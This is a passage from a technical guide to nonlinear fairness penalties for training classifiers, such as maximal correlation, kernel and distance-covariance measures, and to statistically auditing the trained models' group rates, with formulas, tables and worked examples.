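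If the score and the attribute are jointly normal, the maximal correlation equals the absolute Pearson correlation and detects no additional dependence. This result does not apply when the attribute only separates two groups, because joint normality requires both variables to be continuous.

The measure can give a poor training signal when dependence is strongest. The gradient of a correlation ρ with respect to the transformed scores has a typical size proportional to √(1 − ρ²), so it vanishes at ρ = 1. In the example with scores of 0.4, 0.1 and 0.7, moving group B's scores slightly closer to 0.4 leaves the groups just as easy to tell apart, so the penalty stays at its maximum and its gradient is zero. Real scores are rarely separated so perfectly, and most estimators smooth the data, which restores some gradient.

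### Estimating the maximal correlation during training

Most methods find the functions f and g that best expose the dependence in the current scores, hold those functions fixed while updating the classifier to lower the correlation, and then repeat. They differ mainly in which functions they allow.

No search is necessary when both variables have only a few values. A theorem by Witsenhausen from 1975 says that the maximal correlation is the second largest singular value of a matrix with the entries

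P(r, s) / √(P(r) · P(s))

A singular value is the factor by which a matrix stretches vectors in one of its main directions. The largest singular value of this matrix is always 1.

Mary and colleagues turned this into a penalty for continuous variables. They replaced the second singular value with the sum of the squares of all the singular values except the largest. This sum, the χ² (chi-squared) divergence, is an upper bound on HGR², and they estimated it from smoothed versions of the data's distribution. With two groups, the sum has only one term, so the bound is exact. With a numeric attribute, the bound can be very loose. For example, if a person's age band, one of 16, can be determined exactly from the score, HGR² is 1 but the χ² divergence is 15.

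They tested the penalty on neural networks with a binary sensitive attribute, computing it within each true label. The table gives some of the results, with accuracy in percent and the gap in true-positive rates in percentage points. The ± figures are the reported variation between runs.

| Data | Accuracy without → with penalty | Gap without → with penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Adult | 84 → 83 | 14 → 3 |
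| Drug use | 79 → 78 | 15 ± 16 → 0 ± 0 |
| German credit | 74 → 73 | 47 ± 19 → 25 ± 14 |
| Arrhythmia | 74 → 75 | 19 ± 14 → 15 ± 9 |

The penalty worked well on Adult. On the small German credit and Arrhythmia datasets, a support vector machine with a fairness constraint from 2018 reached a gap of 5 points at about the same accuracy. That constraint acts on average scores, so the simpler measure did better there. However, the two methods also use different types of model, and on German credit the unpenalised neural network had a much larger gap than the unpenalised support vector machine.

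Baharlouei and colleagues applied the maximal correlation to the assigned label instead of the score, treating the label as drawn at random with the model's predicted probabilities. With two groups, the best f has a closed form, so training doesn't have to search for it at each step. They proved that the number of steps needed to get within ε of a stationary point, where the gradient is zero, grows as 1/ε² for two groups, compared with 1/ε⁴ for their method for more groups.

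Their penalty with two labels and two groups is

HGR² = p(1 − p) · (m₁ − m₀)² / (m(1 − m))

where m₁ and m₀ are the groups' average probabilities and m is the overall average. This is the squared gap in average scores with a different denominator. It is 0 in the example with scores of 0.4, 0.1 and 0.7, because a random draw would select 40% of each group. The name "maximal correlation" therefore does not guarantee that a penalty detects differences in the shape of the scores. It depends on which output enters the formula.

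In Baharlouei and colleagues' experiment with logistic regression on Adult, raising λ from 0 to 1,000 brought the gap in true-positive rates between men and women close to zero, with a slight increase in test error. For a given gap, their model was more accurate than those from four earlier methods, including the covariance constraint. They attribute the weakness of linear penalties to nonlinear dependence. But with two groups, their own penalty also depends only on average probabilities, so another difference, such as using probabilities instead of logits, must explain the advantage.

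Grari and colleagues train two neural networks to learn f and g. Each training step adjusts the networks to raise the correlation between their outputs, and then adjusts the predictor to lower it. This method handles a continuous score and a continuous attribute without dividing either into bands, and it produced the flattened insurance prices described earlier. They tested it only on regression, with three real datasets, and compared it with a mutual-information penalty.

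*Robust Non-Linear Correlations via Polynomial Regression* (Giuliani and Lombardi, 2025) restricts f and g to polynomials whose degrees the developer chooses. With both degrees at 1, the result is the absolute Pearson correlation, and raising a degree never lowers it. In the example with scores 0.4, 0.1 and 0.7, a degree of 2 for the score is enough to reach the maximum of 1, because (R − 0.4)² is 0 for group A and 0.09 for everyone in group B. On three benchmark datasets, degrees above about 3 added little.

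A version that transforms only one of the two variables can use ordinary least squares and runs nearly 100 times faster than the full search. However, it misses patterns in which neither variable is a function of the other, such as points on a circle.

Giuliani and Lombardi trained neural networks with a limit on the estimated maximal correlation, adjusting λ automatically to meet it. They repeated each experiment on five splits of the data. In the table, R² is the share of variance in the outcome that the model explains, and AUC measures how well the scores rank people by true label.

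| Data and attribute | Limit | Polynomial estimate, training → new data | Neural estimate, training → new data | Performance on new data, no limit → polynomial limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Census, income | 0.4 | 0.36 → 0.36 | 0.35 → 0.35 | R² 0.69 → 0.20 |
| Communities, percentage white | 0.3 | 0.28 → 0.37 | 0.30 → 0.46 | R² 0.52 → 0.27 |
| Adult, age | 0.2 | 0.19 → 0.19 | 0.19 → 0.20 | AUC 0.91 → 0.88 |

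The limits held on new data for the two larger datasets but not for the dataset of 1,994 communities. Enforcing fairness made predictions much worse on the Census data, where the task is to predict child poverty from data that include income. Training on Adult took 15 seconds without a penalty, 22 with the faster version of the polynomial penalty, 57 with the standard version and 73 with the neural penalty. The experiment did not include a model with a Pearson penalty, so it does not show how much of the benefit required a nonlinear measure.

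### An adversary that predicts the attribute

An adversary is a second model, h, that tries to predict S from the score. The classifier trains to predict the true label well while making the adversary's loss large:

minimise over the classifier: prediction loss − λ · (lowest loss that h can reach)

With two groups and squared error, the best adversary outputs P(S = 1 | R), and its error is

p(1 − p) · (1 − HGR²)

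Raising this adversary's lowest error is therefore the same as lowering the maximal correlation. The adversary's flexibility determines which kinds of dependence it can detect. If it can only fit a straight line, its lowest error is p(1 − p) · (1 − ρ²), where ρ is now the Pearson correlation. A squared correlation penalty thus has the same effect as a linear adversary, but does not require training a second model.

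With log loss, the adversary measures mutual information. The definition is

I(R; S) = Σ P(r, s) · log[ P(r, s) / (P(r) · P(s)) ]

with an integral over r if the score is continuous. It equals the log loss of always predicting the base rate p, minus the lowest log loss that an adversary can reach with the score. For two equal groups, the maximum is log 2, or about 0.69. The example with scores of 0.4, 0.1 and 0.7 reaches it, because an adversary can identify every person's group.

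A developer can also estimate mutual information without an adversary, by counting how often each label occurs in each group. If those counts come from the average probabilities, the penalty misses the same dependence as the maximal correlation of a randomly drawn label does, and it is 0 in this example.

An adversary that predicts a numeric attribute can miss nonlinear dependence if it is trained with squared error. In the age example, the average age is 48 at every score, so this adversary learns to predict 48 for everyone, and the classifier would wrongly appear fair. An adversary that predicts a probability for each age band would detect the dependence, because people with a score near 1 are either very young or very old.

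The penalty also depends on how well the adversary predicts the group. An adversary with too few layers or training steps predicts poorly, so its loss is high and the penalty understates the dependence. An adversary that predicts the group perfectly gives the classifier almost no gradient, as happens when the maximal correlation is 1. The adversary in the Google experiments, which was hard to train, received the network's internal representation instead of its score. This is a stricter test because the representation can contain information about the group that the score omits.

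### Kernel dependence and matching score distributions

Kernel methods avoid training a second model. A kernel k(a, b) is a measure of similarity between two values, and the usual choice is the Gaussian kernel

k(a, b) = exp(−(a − b)² / (2σ²))

where the bandwidth σ sets how far apart two values can be and still count as similar. The Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC) measures whether pairs of people with similar scores also tend to have similar attributes. Training computes it in three steps:

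1. Fill one table with the similarity of every pair of scores in the batch, and another with the similarity of every pair of attribute values.
2. From each entry, subtract its row average and its column average, and add the overall average.
3. Multiply the two tables entry by entry and average the products.

With Gaussian kernels on both variables, the population value of the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC) is zero only when the variables are independent. With linear kernels, rᵢ · rⱼ and sᵢ · sⱼ, it equals the squared covariance.

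For two groups, a developer can instead compare the two score distributions directly. The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) is

MMD² = E[k(A, A′)] + E[k(B, B′)] − 2 · E[k(A, B)]

where A and A′ are the scores of two random members of one group, and B and B′ those of two random members of the other. It is zero if pairs from different groups are as similar as pairs from the same group. HSIC with two groups is p²(1 − p)² · MMD², apart from a constant that depends on how the developer codes similarity between groups. The two penalties differ mainly in how they treat small groups. If one group makes up 1.4% of the data, as borrowers under 25 do in the credit records, the factor p²(1 − p)² is more than 300 times smaller than for equal groups. MMD does not shrink in this way.

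The bandwidth determines what the penalty detects. These are the values of MMD² for the example with scores of 0.4, 0.1 and 0.7:

| Bandwidth σ | MMD² |
|---|---|
| 0.03 | 1.5 |
| 0.3 | 0.35 |
| 3 | 0.00007 |

With a very wide kernel, MMD² is approximately the squared gap in average scores divided by σ², so the penalty again detects only linear dependence. With a very narrow kernel, MMD² is large but has almost no gradient, because scores ten bandwidths apart count as completely dissimilar and remain so after a small move. A common rule sets σ to the median distance between pairs of scores, which is 0.3 here.

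The Cauchy–Schwarz divergence uses the same three averages in a ratio:

D = log E[k(A, A′)] + log E[k(B, B′)] − 2 · log E[k(A, B)]

In the example, the Cauchy–Schwarz divergence D is 0.43 at σ = 0.3. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Cauchy-Schwarz Fairness Regularizer*, argue for this divergence partly because it never exceeds the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between distributions, when both groups' scores are normally distributed. They call this a tighter bound. But a limit on a smaller measure is easier to meet, so a low Cauchy–Schwarz divergence does not guarantee a low Kullback–Leibler divergence, and the case for using the Cauchy–Schwarz divergence has to rest on experiments.

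Liu and colleagues compared it with four other penalties on neural networks, using ten random splits of each dataset. They tuned each method's settings by cross-validation. The table shows results on the Adult data with gender as the attribute, and the gaps are in percentage points.

| Penalty | Accuracy | Gap in positive decisions | Gap in true-positive rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 16.5 | 8 |
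| Gap in average probabilities | 82.4% | 1.3 | 20 |
| HSIC | 82.9% | 2.7 | 18 |
| MMD on the internal representation | 81.9% | 2.5 | 18 |
| Mutual information | 81.8% | 0.7 | 12 |
| Cauchy–Schwarz | 83.3% | 2.4 | 2 |

The gap in average probabilities equals the covariance penalty up to a constant factor. This linear penalty left a smaller gap in decisions than the Cauchy–Schwarz penalty, 1.3 points against 2.4, but lost 0.9 points of accuracy. It was good enough for demographic parity on this dataset. But on COMPAS, with gender as the attribute, the linear penalty left a gap of 5.8 points and Cauchy–Schwarz left 1.3, with accuracy of about 64% for both.

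Each row of the table is one point on a trade-off curve, so Liu and colleagues also varied the weights. The Cauchy–Schwarz penalty gave the smallest gap at most levels of accuracy. On Adult, the gap rose abruptly at about 82% accuracy under the other penalties and at about 85% under Cauchy–Schwarz.

The difference in true-positive rates is the most striking result and the hardest to explain, because the Cauchy–Schwarz penalty covers everyone and doesn't use the true label. A developer who needs equal true-positive rates should compute the penalty among people with Y = 1 instead of relying on this side effect. The MMD row is also weak evidence about matching scores, because that penalty was applied to an inner layer of the network.

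All these kernel penalties compare every pair of people in a batch, so the computation they need grows with the square of the batch size. A batch of 256 has about 65,000 ordered pairs, and a batch of 4,096 has about 17 million.

### Distance covariance for mixed attributes

Distance covariance works like HSIC, but uses ordinary distances instead of similarities, so it has no bandwidth to choose:

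dCov²(R, S) = E[|R − R′| · |S − S′|] + E|R − R′| · E|S − S′| − 2 · E[|R − R′| · |S − S″|]

Here R and S belong to one random person, R′ and S′ to another, and S″ to a third. In the example with scores of 0.4, 0.1 and 0.7, the measure is 0.15 + 0.1125 − 0.225 = 0.0375. It is zero only when R and S are independent. Its gradient does not vanish in this example, because the value falls steadily as group B's scores move towards 0.4.

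The attribute can be a list of numbers, with distance computed in the usual Euclidean way, so one penalty can cover sex, ethnicity and age together:

```
function dist_cov(r, s):          # s: one row per person,
    A = |r[i] - r[j]| for all i, j   # one column per attribute
    B = length of (s[i] - s[j]) for all i, j
    A = A - row_means(A) - column_means(A) + mean(A)
    B = B - row_means(B) - column_means(B) + mean(B)
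    return mean(A * B)
```

The columns need a common scale. If sex is coded 0 or 1 and age is in years, two people aged 30 and 50 are 20 apart if they are the same sex and 20.02 apart if they are not, so sex has almost no effect on the penalty. Like other penalties computed from batches, this simple version is also slightly positive on average for independent data.

Lee, Antonio and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning with Multitype Protected Attributes*, use a version without that upward bias. It can be slightly negative, which does no harm in training. They compared two ways of covering several attributes. The joint version measures dependence among all the variables at once, including between the sensitive attributes. If age and ethnicity are linked in a dataset, no model can remove that link, so this penalty cannot reach zero, and it can become unstable at high weights. The concatenated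 version joins the attributes into one list, as in the code above, and measures only their dependence with the prediction.

On COMPAS, the attributes were sex, ethnicity in four categories, and age as a number, and the model also received them as inputs. Lee and colleagues set the weights so that both versions had about the same effect on validation data, then measured each model on the held-out 20%. The last column is the share of the prediction's variance that lies between subgroup averages, so 0 means the subgroup averages are equal.

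| Model | Accuracy | Variance between subgroups |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 66.3% | 25.0% |
| Joint, λ = 10 | 64.6% | 10.5% |
| Concatenated, λ = 25 | 63.2% | 9.1% |

Statistical tests still rejected independence after training with either version. Lee and colleagues expected this, because they chose mild weights to preserve accuracy. Differences remained among the youngest and oldest people in some subgroups, and only 71 people in the training data were over 65. Training with a measure that is zero only under independence does not make a model independent of the attribute if the penalty weight is moderate or some ages are rare.

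The second dataset had 100,000 motor insurance policies. The attributes were sex and ten regions, and the model did not receive them. The concatenated penalty cut the variance between subgroups from 8.1% to 0.6% of the total. Prediction error, on a standard measure for claim counts, rose by 0.8%. Lee and colleagues did not compare distance covariance with a linear penalty on either dataset.

Concatenation weakens the penalty on intersectional disparities. In the earlier example, where two of the four combinations of sex and race have a selection rate of 60% and the other two have 40%, the distance covariance between the decision and the concatenated codes is 0.0029. It would be 0.0071 if the same 20-point gap were between the sexes instead. Merging sex and race into one attribute with four indicators gives 0.0071 in both cases. Merging is therefore better for categorical attributes if each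 combination has enough people, while concatenation is useful for combining them with numbers such as age.

The size of distance covariance depends on the scale of the scores, so its λ does not transfer between datasets. Lee and colleagues suggest starting near the unpenalised model's loss divided by its penalty value. On COMPAS, the penalty value was 0.0133, so a loss of 0.6 would give a starting λ of about 45. Most of the improvement had already occurred at λ = 5, so the search should extend well below the starting point.

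### Why a flexible measure can mislead

Because the maximal correlation allows any functions of score and group, it can equal 1 in a finite sample even if the two are independent in the population. This happens when every person in the sample has a different score, since a function can then map each score to that person's group. Estimators therefore have to restrict the functions, and the restriction determines how much dependence they find by chance.

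The effect is easy to calculate for two groups. If the score is independent of the group and a method fits k freely chosen coefficients besides the constant, the average squared correlation in a sample of n people is k / (n − 1). For a batch of 256:

| Functions of the score | Average squared correlation under independence |
|---|---|
| Straight line | 0.004 |
| Polynomial of degree 5 | 0.020 |
| Separate value for each of 16 equal bands | 0.059 |
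| Separate value for every score, all different | 1 |

In a batch of 256, a penalty on 16 bands has a noise level of about 0.24 on the scale of the correlation itself, so part of each gradient step removes patterns that exist only in that batch. With 20,000 people, the squared correlation for 16 bands falls to 0.0008, so this noise is mostly not a problem for a measure computed on a large sample. If the attribute is numeric and also split into 16 bands, the χ² divergence in a batch of 256 averages 0.88 under independence.

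Giuliani and Lombardi found the same problem in the neural estimator. On noisy points around a circle, it overestimated the true value, and its learned functions gave a much lower correlation on new points from the same distribution. Estimators also disagree. The method based on smoothed distributions often underestimated the true value, as did the polynomial method, with degree 5, on a pattern that oscillated too rapidly for it to fit. The neural estimate varied strongly across 30 random seeds on the same data, while the polynomial estimate did not change. A reported maximal correlation of 0.3 therefore means little without the estimator and its settings, and two models are comparable only if the same estimator measured both.

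These penalties are also harder to interpret. A covariance can be translated into a gap in average scores, but a maximal correlation of 0.3 does not show who has the higher scores or by how much. Plotting the fitted functions f and g helps with the neural and polynomial estimators, but Mary and colleagues' method never produces these functions explicitly.

Giuliani and colleagues also object that the maximal correlation responds to any dependence, including a spread that grows with age while the average stays the same. This objection holds even with unlimited data. They suggest that another, legitimate variable might explain such a spread. For a model that sets prices, this can be a good reason to penalise only dependence in the average. It is a weaker reason for a classifier with a threshold, because a difference in spread can produce unequal decisions.

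They also object that the maximal correlation ignores scale. Shrinking all price differences to a tenth leaves it unchanged, even though customers would then pay almost the same as each other. This matters for regression but much less for threshold decisions, which depend on where the scores lie relative to the threshold.

A system with one fixed threshold also doesn't need full independence. For example, the fair classifier for the celebrity photographs still had a large gap in average scores.

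### An indicator with a chosen degree

The configurable indicator of Giuliani and colleagues adds up the absolute coefficients from a regression of the score on powers of the attribute. Because it does not transform the score, it measures only how the average score changes with the attribute. At degree 1 it equals the covariance penalty divided by a constant that depends only on the data, and each higher degree lets the penalty detect one more shape of dependence.

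The developer can also limit each coefficient separately. An insurer might accept that predicted risk rises steadily with age but forbid any curved relationship, by setting a generous limit on the linear coefficient and zero on the higher ones. The maximal correlation doesn't allow this, because its functions combine linear and curved shapes.

Restricting the indicator to polynomials does not prevent overfitting if the degree is high. Giuliani and colleagues trained neural networks on the crime data, with a penalty meant to keep the indicator within 20% of its value in the recorded outcomes. With race as two groups and degree 1, the indicator was 10% of that value in training and 24% on new data. With the percentage of Black residents as a numeric attribute and degree 5, it was 21% in training but 98% on new data. R² on new data was 0.45 in both cases, compared with 0.58 without a penalty.

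Because the attributes differ, the two results don't isolate the effect of the degree, but they suggest that five coefficients are too many for 1,994 communities. On Adult, with age as the attribute and degree 5, the model missed the limit even in training, at 91%. It still reduced the indicator from about four times the recorded value, and accuracy stayed at 83%. A developer should start at degree 2 and add another degree only if the average score on held-out data still shows a pattern across the attribute.

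### Choosing a penalty

A nonlinear penalty is worth using when a linear one has left a measurable gap and there is enough data to estimate the gap's shape. The sample sizes below are rules of thumb and are for people whose attribute is known and, for within-label penalties, who also have the relevant label.

| Attribute | Training examples | Model | Reasonable penalty to try first |
|---|---|---|---|
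| Two groups | A few hundred in the smaller group | Linear, or strongly regularised | Covariance or correlation |
| Two groups, fixed threshold | Thousands in each group | Any | Sigmoid surrogate centred on the threshold |
| Two groups, threshold may change | Thousands in each group | Neural network or other flexible model | MMD or Cauchy–Schwarz on the scores |
| Several groups or intersections | Hundreds in each group | Linear, or strongly regularised | Covariance with one indicator per group |
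| Several groups or intersections, threshold may change | Thousands in each group | Flexible | Distance covariance with the merged attribute |
| One numeric attribute | A few thousand | Any | Configurable indicator of degree 2 |
| One numeric attribute, spread also matters | Tens of thousands | Flexible | Maximal correlation with polynomials of degree 2 or 3 |
| Numeric and categorical attributes together | Tens of thousands | Flexible | Distance covariance with standardised, concatenated attributes |

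## Checking the trained classifier

A correlation penalty near zero at the end of training shows that the classifier's scores have little linear correlation with the protected attribute on the training data. The scores may still depend on the attribute nonlinearly, and the correlation may be larger for new people or in the decisions made from the scores. An audit therefore has to test the classifier's decisions on held-out data, with a measure of dependence that played no part in training.

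Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, show why the check should use a measure that wasn't used in training. They trained a network to judge the sentiment of tweets while an adversary tried to predict the author's race from the network's internal representation. Half the tweets came from each group, and after 50 rounds of training the adversary was right 49.0% of the time, about the rate expected by chance. They then froze the network and trained a new classifier, with the same architecture as the adversary, to predict race from the same data. It was right 56.0% of the time, and 59.7% on tweets the network had never seen, so the representation still contained information about race.

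The same problem affects comparisons between penalties. Giuliani and Lombardi scored each network with the penalty used to train it. They warn that these scores cannot rank the methods, because each score has a slightly different meaning and nobody knows the true correlation. Two models can be compared only on the same measure, preferably one that neither was trained with.

A model can also meet its own fairness criterion while moving away from another. *Robustness Within a Fairness Budget* (2026) tightened a demographic-parity limit on classifiers whose inputs an attacker had perturbed. As the limit tightened, men's true-positive rate under logistic regression went from 17.3 points above women's to 3.0 points below it.

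Held-out data matter most for flexible models. A network that classifies every training example correctly has a true-positive rate of 100% and a false-positive rate of zero in both groups, so its error-rate gaps on those examples are zero no matter how it treats new people. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell, 2023) cites a review of fairness methods in computer vision that found none that used held-out data to estimate error rates.

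### Rates for each group, with intervals

The first table in an audit gives the decision rate and both error rates for each group at the threshold in use, along with the counts. Fairlearn is an open-source toolkit, and the examples in Fairlearn's *Mitigation* guide compute such rates with a tool called MetricFrame:

```
rates = MetricFrame(
    metrics={"people": count,
             "selected": selection_rate,
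             "TPR": true_positive_rate,
             "FPR": false_positive_rate},
    y_true=y_test, y_pred=d_test, sensitive_features=s_test)
print(rates.by_group)
```

For a hypothetical classifier, the table might look like this, with 95% intervals in brackets:

| | Group 0 | Group 1 |
|---|---|---|
| People | 9,000 | 1,000 |
| Selected | 26.2% (25.3–27.1) | 25.6% (22.9–28.3) |
| People with Y = 1 | 2,000 | 200 |
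| True-positive rate | 83% (81.4–84.6) | 80% (74.5–85.5) |
| People with Y = 0 | 7,000 | 800 |
| False-positive rate | 10% (9.3–10.7) | 12% (9.7–14.3) |

The interval for a rate q measured on n people is approximately

q ± 1.96 · √(q(1 − q) / n)

The sample size for a group's true-positive rate is the number of positives in the group, not the size of the whole group. With 200 positives and a rate of 0.8, the 95% margin of error is 1.96 × 0.0283, or about 5.5 percentage points. The margin for the gap between the groups is slightly wider, at 5.8 points, because the other group's rate is uncertain too. The measured gap of 3 points therefore has an interval from −2.8 to 8.8, which is too wide to confirm or rule out a 3-point gap.

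An audit that tests at the 5% level has an 80% chance of detecting a gap about 2.8 times the gap's standard error, or 8.3 points here. To have the same chance of detecting a 3-point gap, it would need about 1,400 positives in the smaller group, even if the larger group's rate were known exactly.

A non-significant difference is not enough to claim parity. The auditor should fix a tolerance in advance and claim parity only if the whole confidence interval for the difference lies inside it. *KAISEN* (Roy, Girmachew and Chavan, 2026), a study of audits on synthetic clinical data, lists three explanations for a clean result: there is no disparity, the audit examined the wrong features, or the subgroup was too small. The audit prints the same output in all three cases. In simulations for *FairTree* (2026), one permutation test almost never detected moderate differences between groups that another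 test often found.

The interval formula breaks down when the rate is near 0 or 1. If a classifier wrongly flags none of 50 people, the formula gives an interval of zero width, but the true rate could be as high as about 6%. Exact binomial intervals avoid this. If some people appear in the data several times, as hospital patients often do, the auditor should resample people instead of records.

### Which group moved

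The gap between two groups can shrink because the model got better for one group or because it got worse for the other. Suppose a cancer-screening model finds 85% of the cancers in group 0 and 65% in group 1, and three penalised versions each cut the gap to one percentage point.

| Model | Found, group 0 | Found, group 1 | Missed, out of 1,000 cancers in each group |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 85% | 65% | 500 |
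| A | 84% | 83% | 330 |
| B | 75% | 74% | 510 |
| C | 64% | 63% | 730 |

Model C has equalized the groups by missing more cancers in both. Mittelstadt and colleagues use the term "levelling down" for lowering the better-off group's performance to achieve equality without helping the other group. They point out that fairness reports usually reduce two group rates to one difference, which hides the loss. Google's second group had a milder form of this problem, since its ratio improved but its own error rate did not.

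How often mitigation leaves every group worse off depends on the task and the method. *Software Fairness Dilemma* (2025) tested eight mitigation methods on tabular data, and all of them lowered the favoured group's rates and raised the other's. Earlier work on images and text had mostly found losses for both groups. *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (2025) found that threshold adjustment met its equalized-odds limit by lowering every group's performance by a similar amount. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025) found that Meta's deployed system reduced demographic differences on the metrics that a settlement prescribed, but also raised advertisers' costs, so fewer people saw ads for opportunities.

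An audit should show each group's rates before and after the penalty, on the same people. *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (2026) uses a suitable standard, that parity should improve without materially reducing any group's performance. The comparison should include both false-positive and false-negative rates, because a model can raise its true-positive rate just by flagging more people.

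Testing both models on the same people also makes the change easier to measure. Suppose that among 200 positives the new model finds 14 that the old one missed and misses 6 that the old one found. The gain is 8 out of 200, or 4 percentage points, with a standard error of about 2.2 points. Two separate samples of 200 would give a standard error of about 4 points.

### Neighbouring thresholds and score distributions

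The auditor should recompute the table at every threshold an operator might plausibly adopt. A small change in the threshold can matter if one group has many more scores near it than the other. If 3% of group 1 and 1% of group 0 score between 0.50 and 0.52, raising the threshold from 0.50 to 0.52 changes the selection gap by 2 percentage points.

Scores can also shift while the threshold stays fixed. In *Same Model, Different People*, Zhang and Chu (2026) audited fixed models at different numerical precisions. One language model, which classified people's employment status, selected 45% of them at full precision and 54% at 8-bit precision. The selection gap between the sexes fell from 5.7 to 4.2 points, so the model passed a 5-point limit. With its selection rate matched to the original's, the 8-bit version failed again. An audit should therefore run the model exactly as the service will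 run it.

For a smaller language model and two types of tabular model, low-precision configurations changed 6 of the 17 borderline pass-or-fail verdicts (those whose sampling interval contained the limit) and none of the other 43.

Plotting the cumulative distribution of scores for each group covers all thresholds together. Let F₀(t) and F₁(t) be the shares of the two groups that score at most t. The gap in acceptance rates at threshold t is F₀(t) − F₁(t). *Retiring ΔDP* (2023) proposes the area between the two curves as a measure:

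ABCC = ∫ |F₀(t) − F₁(t)| dt, for t from 0 to 1

The ABCC is the size of the decision gap averaged over all thresholds. Without the absolute value, the integral is the gap in average scores. In the earlier example, where group A scores 0.4 and group B scores 0.1 or 0.7, the signed areas on either side of 0.4 are 0.15 and −0.15. These cancel, but the ABCC is 0.30.

The ABCC gives equal weight to thresholds that nobody would use, so it can only supplement the table of rates. Sampling noise also makes it slightly positive even when the groups have identical distributions.

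### Continuous attributes and intersections

For age or income, the auditor should plot the decision rate and error rates along the attribute, with a confidence interval at each point. Estimating a rate near 30% to within 5 points takes about 320 people per band, so 5,000 test cases support about 15 bands. Estimating an error rate takes 320 people with the relevant label in each band. The auditor should fix the cut points before looking at the results, then repeat the analysis with the cut points shifted by half a band to check whether any pattern depends on where the cuts fall.

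Intersections of groups have far fewer members than the groups themselves, so gaps in them are harder to detect. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) simulated subgroups of different sizes with a gap of 15 points. Its test detected the gap in about 9% of runs when the subgroup had 5 members and 95% when it had 120.

Some groups are too small for any result to be statistically significant. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) maps this limit for different group sizes and overall refusal rates. For example, if a classifier refuses 80% of all applicants, the probability that it refuses all of 13 unrelated applicants is 0.8¹³, or 5.5%. It could therefore refuse every member of a 13-person group without failing a one-sided binomial test at the 5% level.

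*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* recommends reporting such groups as unresolved, with their counts, raw gaps and intervals. If an auditor suspects harm, the next step is to examine the model's features and how the organisation makes its decisions.

Testing many groups makes false alarms more likely. With 32 independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 81% if there are no real gaps. Holm's correction sorts the p-values and compares the smallest with 0.05/32, the next with 0.05/31 and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. This keeps the chance of any false alarm to at most 5%, but makes real gaps in small groups even harder to detect.

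### Repeated training runs

Two training runs that differ only in random seed can have different fairness gaps. *On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness* (2023) describes earlier work in which changing the seed alone greatly changed fairness. It also cites a study of clinical text in which mitigation methods gave no significant improvement after the researchers accounted for this randomness.

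Repeated runs show whether a training method is reliable, but they do not replace an audit of the model that will be deployed. If the gap is normally distributed across runs, with a mean of 1 point and a standard deviation of 3, about one run in nine has a gap of more than 5 points in either direction. The spread between runs also leaves out sampling error if all the runs use the same test set.

### A permutation test of dependence

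A permutation test shows whether the link between score and attribute is stronger than chance would produce.

1. Choose a statistic that can detect nonlinear dependence, such as distance covariance, and compute it on the held-out scores and attributes.
2. Shuffle the attribute column at random and leave the scores in place. This keeps both distributions but breaks any link between them.
3. Compute the statistic again.
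4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, for example 999 times.
5. Compute the p-value as (1 + the number of shuffles with a statistic at least as large as the original) / (1 + the number of shuffles).

For equalized odds, the auditor runs the test separately among people with Y = 1 and people with Y = 0.

For example, eight people in group A all score 0.4, and in group B four score 0.1 and four score 0.7. There are 12,870 ways to divide these 16 people into two groups of eight, and 142 of them give a distance covariance at least as large as the actual one, so the p-value is 142 / 12,870, or about 0.011. If the statistic is the absolute correlation, the actual value is zero, so every division matches or exceeds it and the p-value is 1.

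DiCiccio, Vasudevan and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Fairness Using Permutation Tests*, tested FairTest, an auditing tool that shuffles data and recomputes the Pearson correlation. In one simulation, the size of a model's errors depended strongly on the attribute, but FairTest reported dependence in only 1% of runs. Their corrected test, which also used the correlation, reported it in 5% of runs, no more often than with independent data.

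Shuffling needs more care when we test whether one rate is equal across groups. DiCiccio and colleagues simulated two groups of 200 people, with 80% positives in one and 20% in the other, and a classifier that found 90% of the positives in both. A plain permutation test on the gap in false-negative rates raised a false alarm in 12% of runs instead of the intended 5%. Shuffling gives each group about 100 positives, so the standard error of the gap is about 4.2 points, but the real groups have 160 and 40 positives and a standard error of 5.3 points. Dividing each gap by its own estimated standard error, in the original data and in every shuffle, reduced the false alarms to 4.9%.

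A p-value does not measure the size of the dependence. With 100,000 people, a difference that affects hardly any decisions can be highly significant, so the auditor has to read the p-value alongside the table of rates.

### A probe that predicts the group

A probe is a model that an auditor trains to predict group membership from the trained classifier's score. The auditor trains the probe on half of the held-out data and tests it on the other half. With a single score as input, the probe can be as simple as the share of group 1 in each of 20 score bands.

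Accuracy is a poor measure of a probe when one group is small. If 1.4% of people belong to that group, a probe that never predicts it is right 98.6% of the time. The AUC is better, but it should come from the probe's output, not the raw score. In the 16-person example, the raw score has an AUC of 0.5 because group B's scores are above group A's as often as below. A probe that learns the pattern has an AUC of 1.

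With two groups, the earlier formula for an adversary also estimates the maximal correlation from the probe's squared error. For groups of equal size and an error of 0.22, HGR² is about 1 − 0.22/0.25 = 0.12, so the maximal correlation is about 0.35.

A score that predicts the group can still give equal decision rates at a fixed threshold, so a successful probe does not prove that the decisions are unfair. An auditor checking for equalized odds should train the probe separately within each true label, so that differences in base rates between groups do not affect the result.

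### Three correlations that agree

Coston (2026), in *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms*, gives an example where several measures lead to the same conclusion. The models used admission-test scores and undergraduate grades to predict whether a law student's first-year grades would be above the median. One was an ordinary logistic regression, and another was trained against an adversary that tried to predict race, coded as white or non-white. A quarter of the data was held out for evaluation.

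| Link between score and race | Logistic regression | Trained against a race adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Pearson correlation | 0.39 | 0.10 |
| Spearman correlation | 0.33 | 0.12 |
| Kendall correlation | 0.27 | 0.09 |
| AUC for race, from the raw score | 0.89 | 0.64 |

The ordinary model's score was more strongly correlated with race than with first-year grades, final grades or passing the bar exam on all three correlation measures. After adversarial training, its correlation with race was weaker than its correlation with any of those outcomes. The correlation with gender was close to zero throughout.

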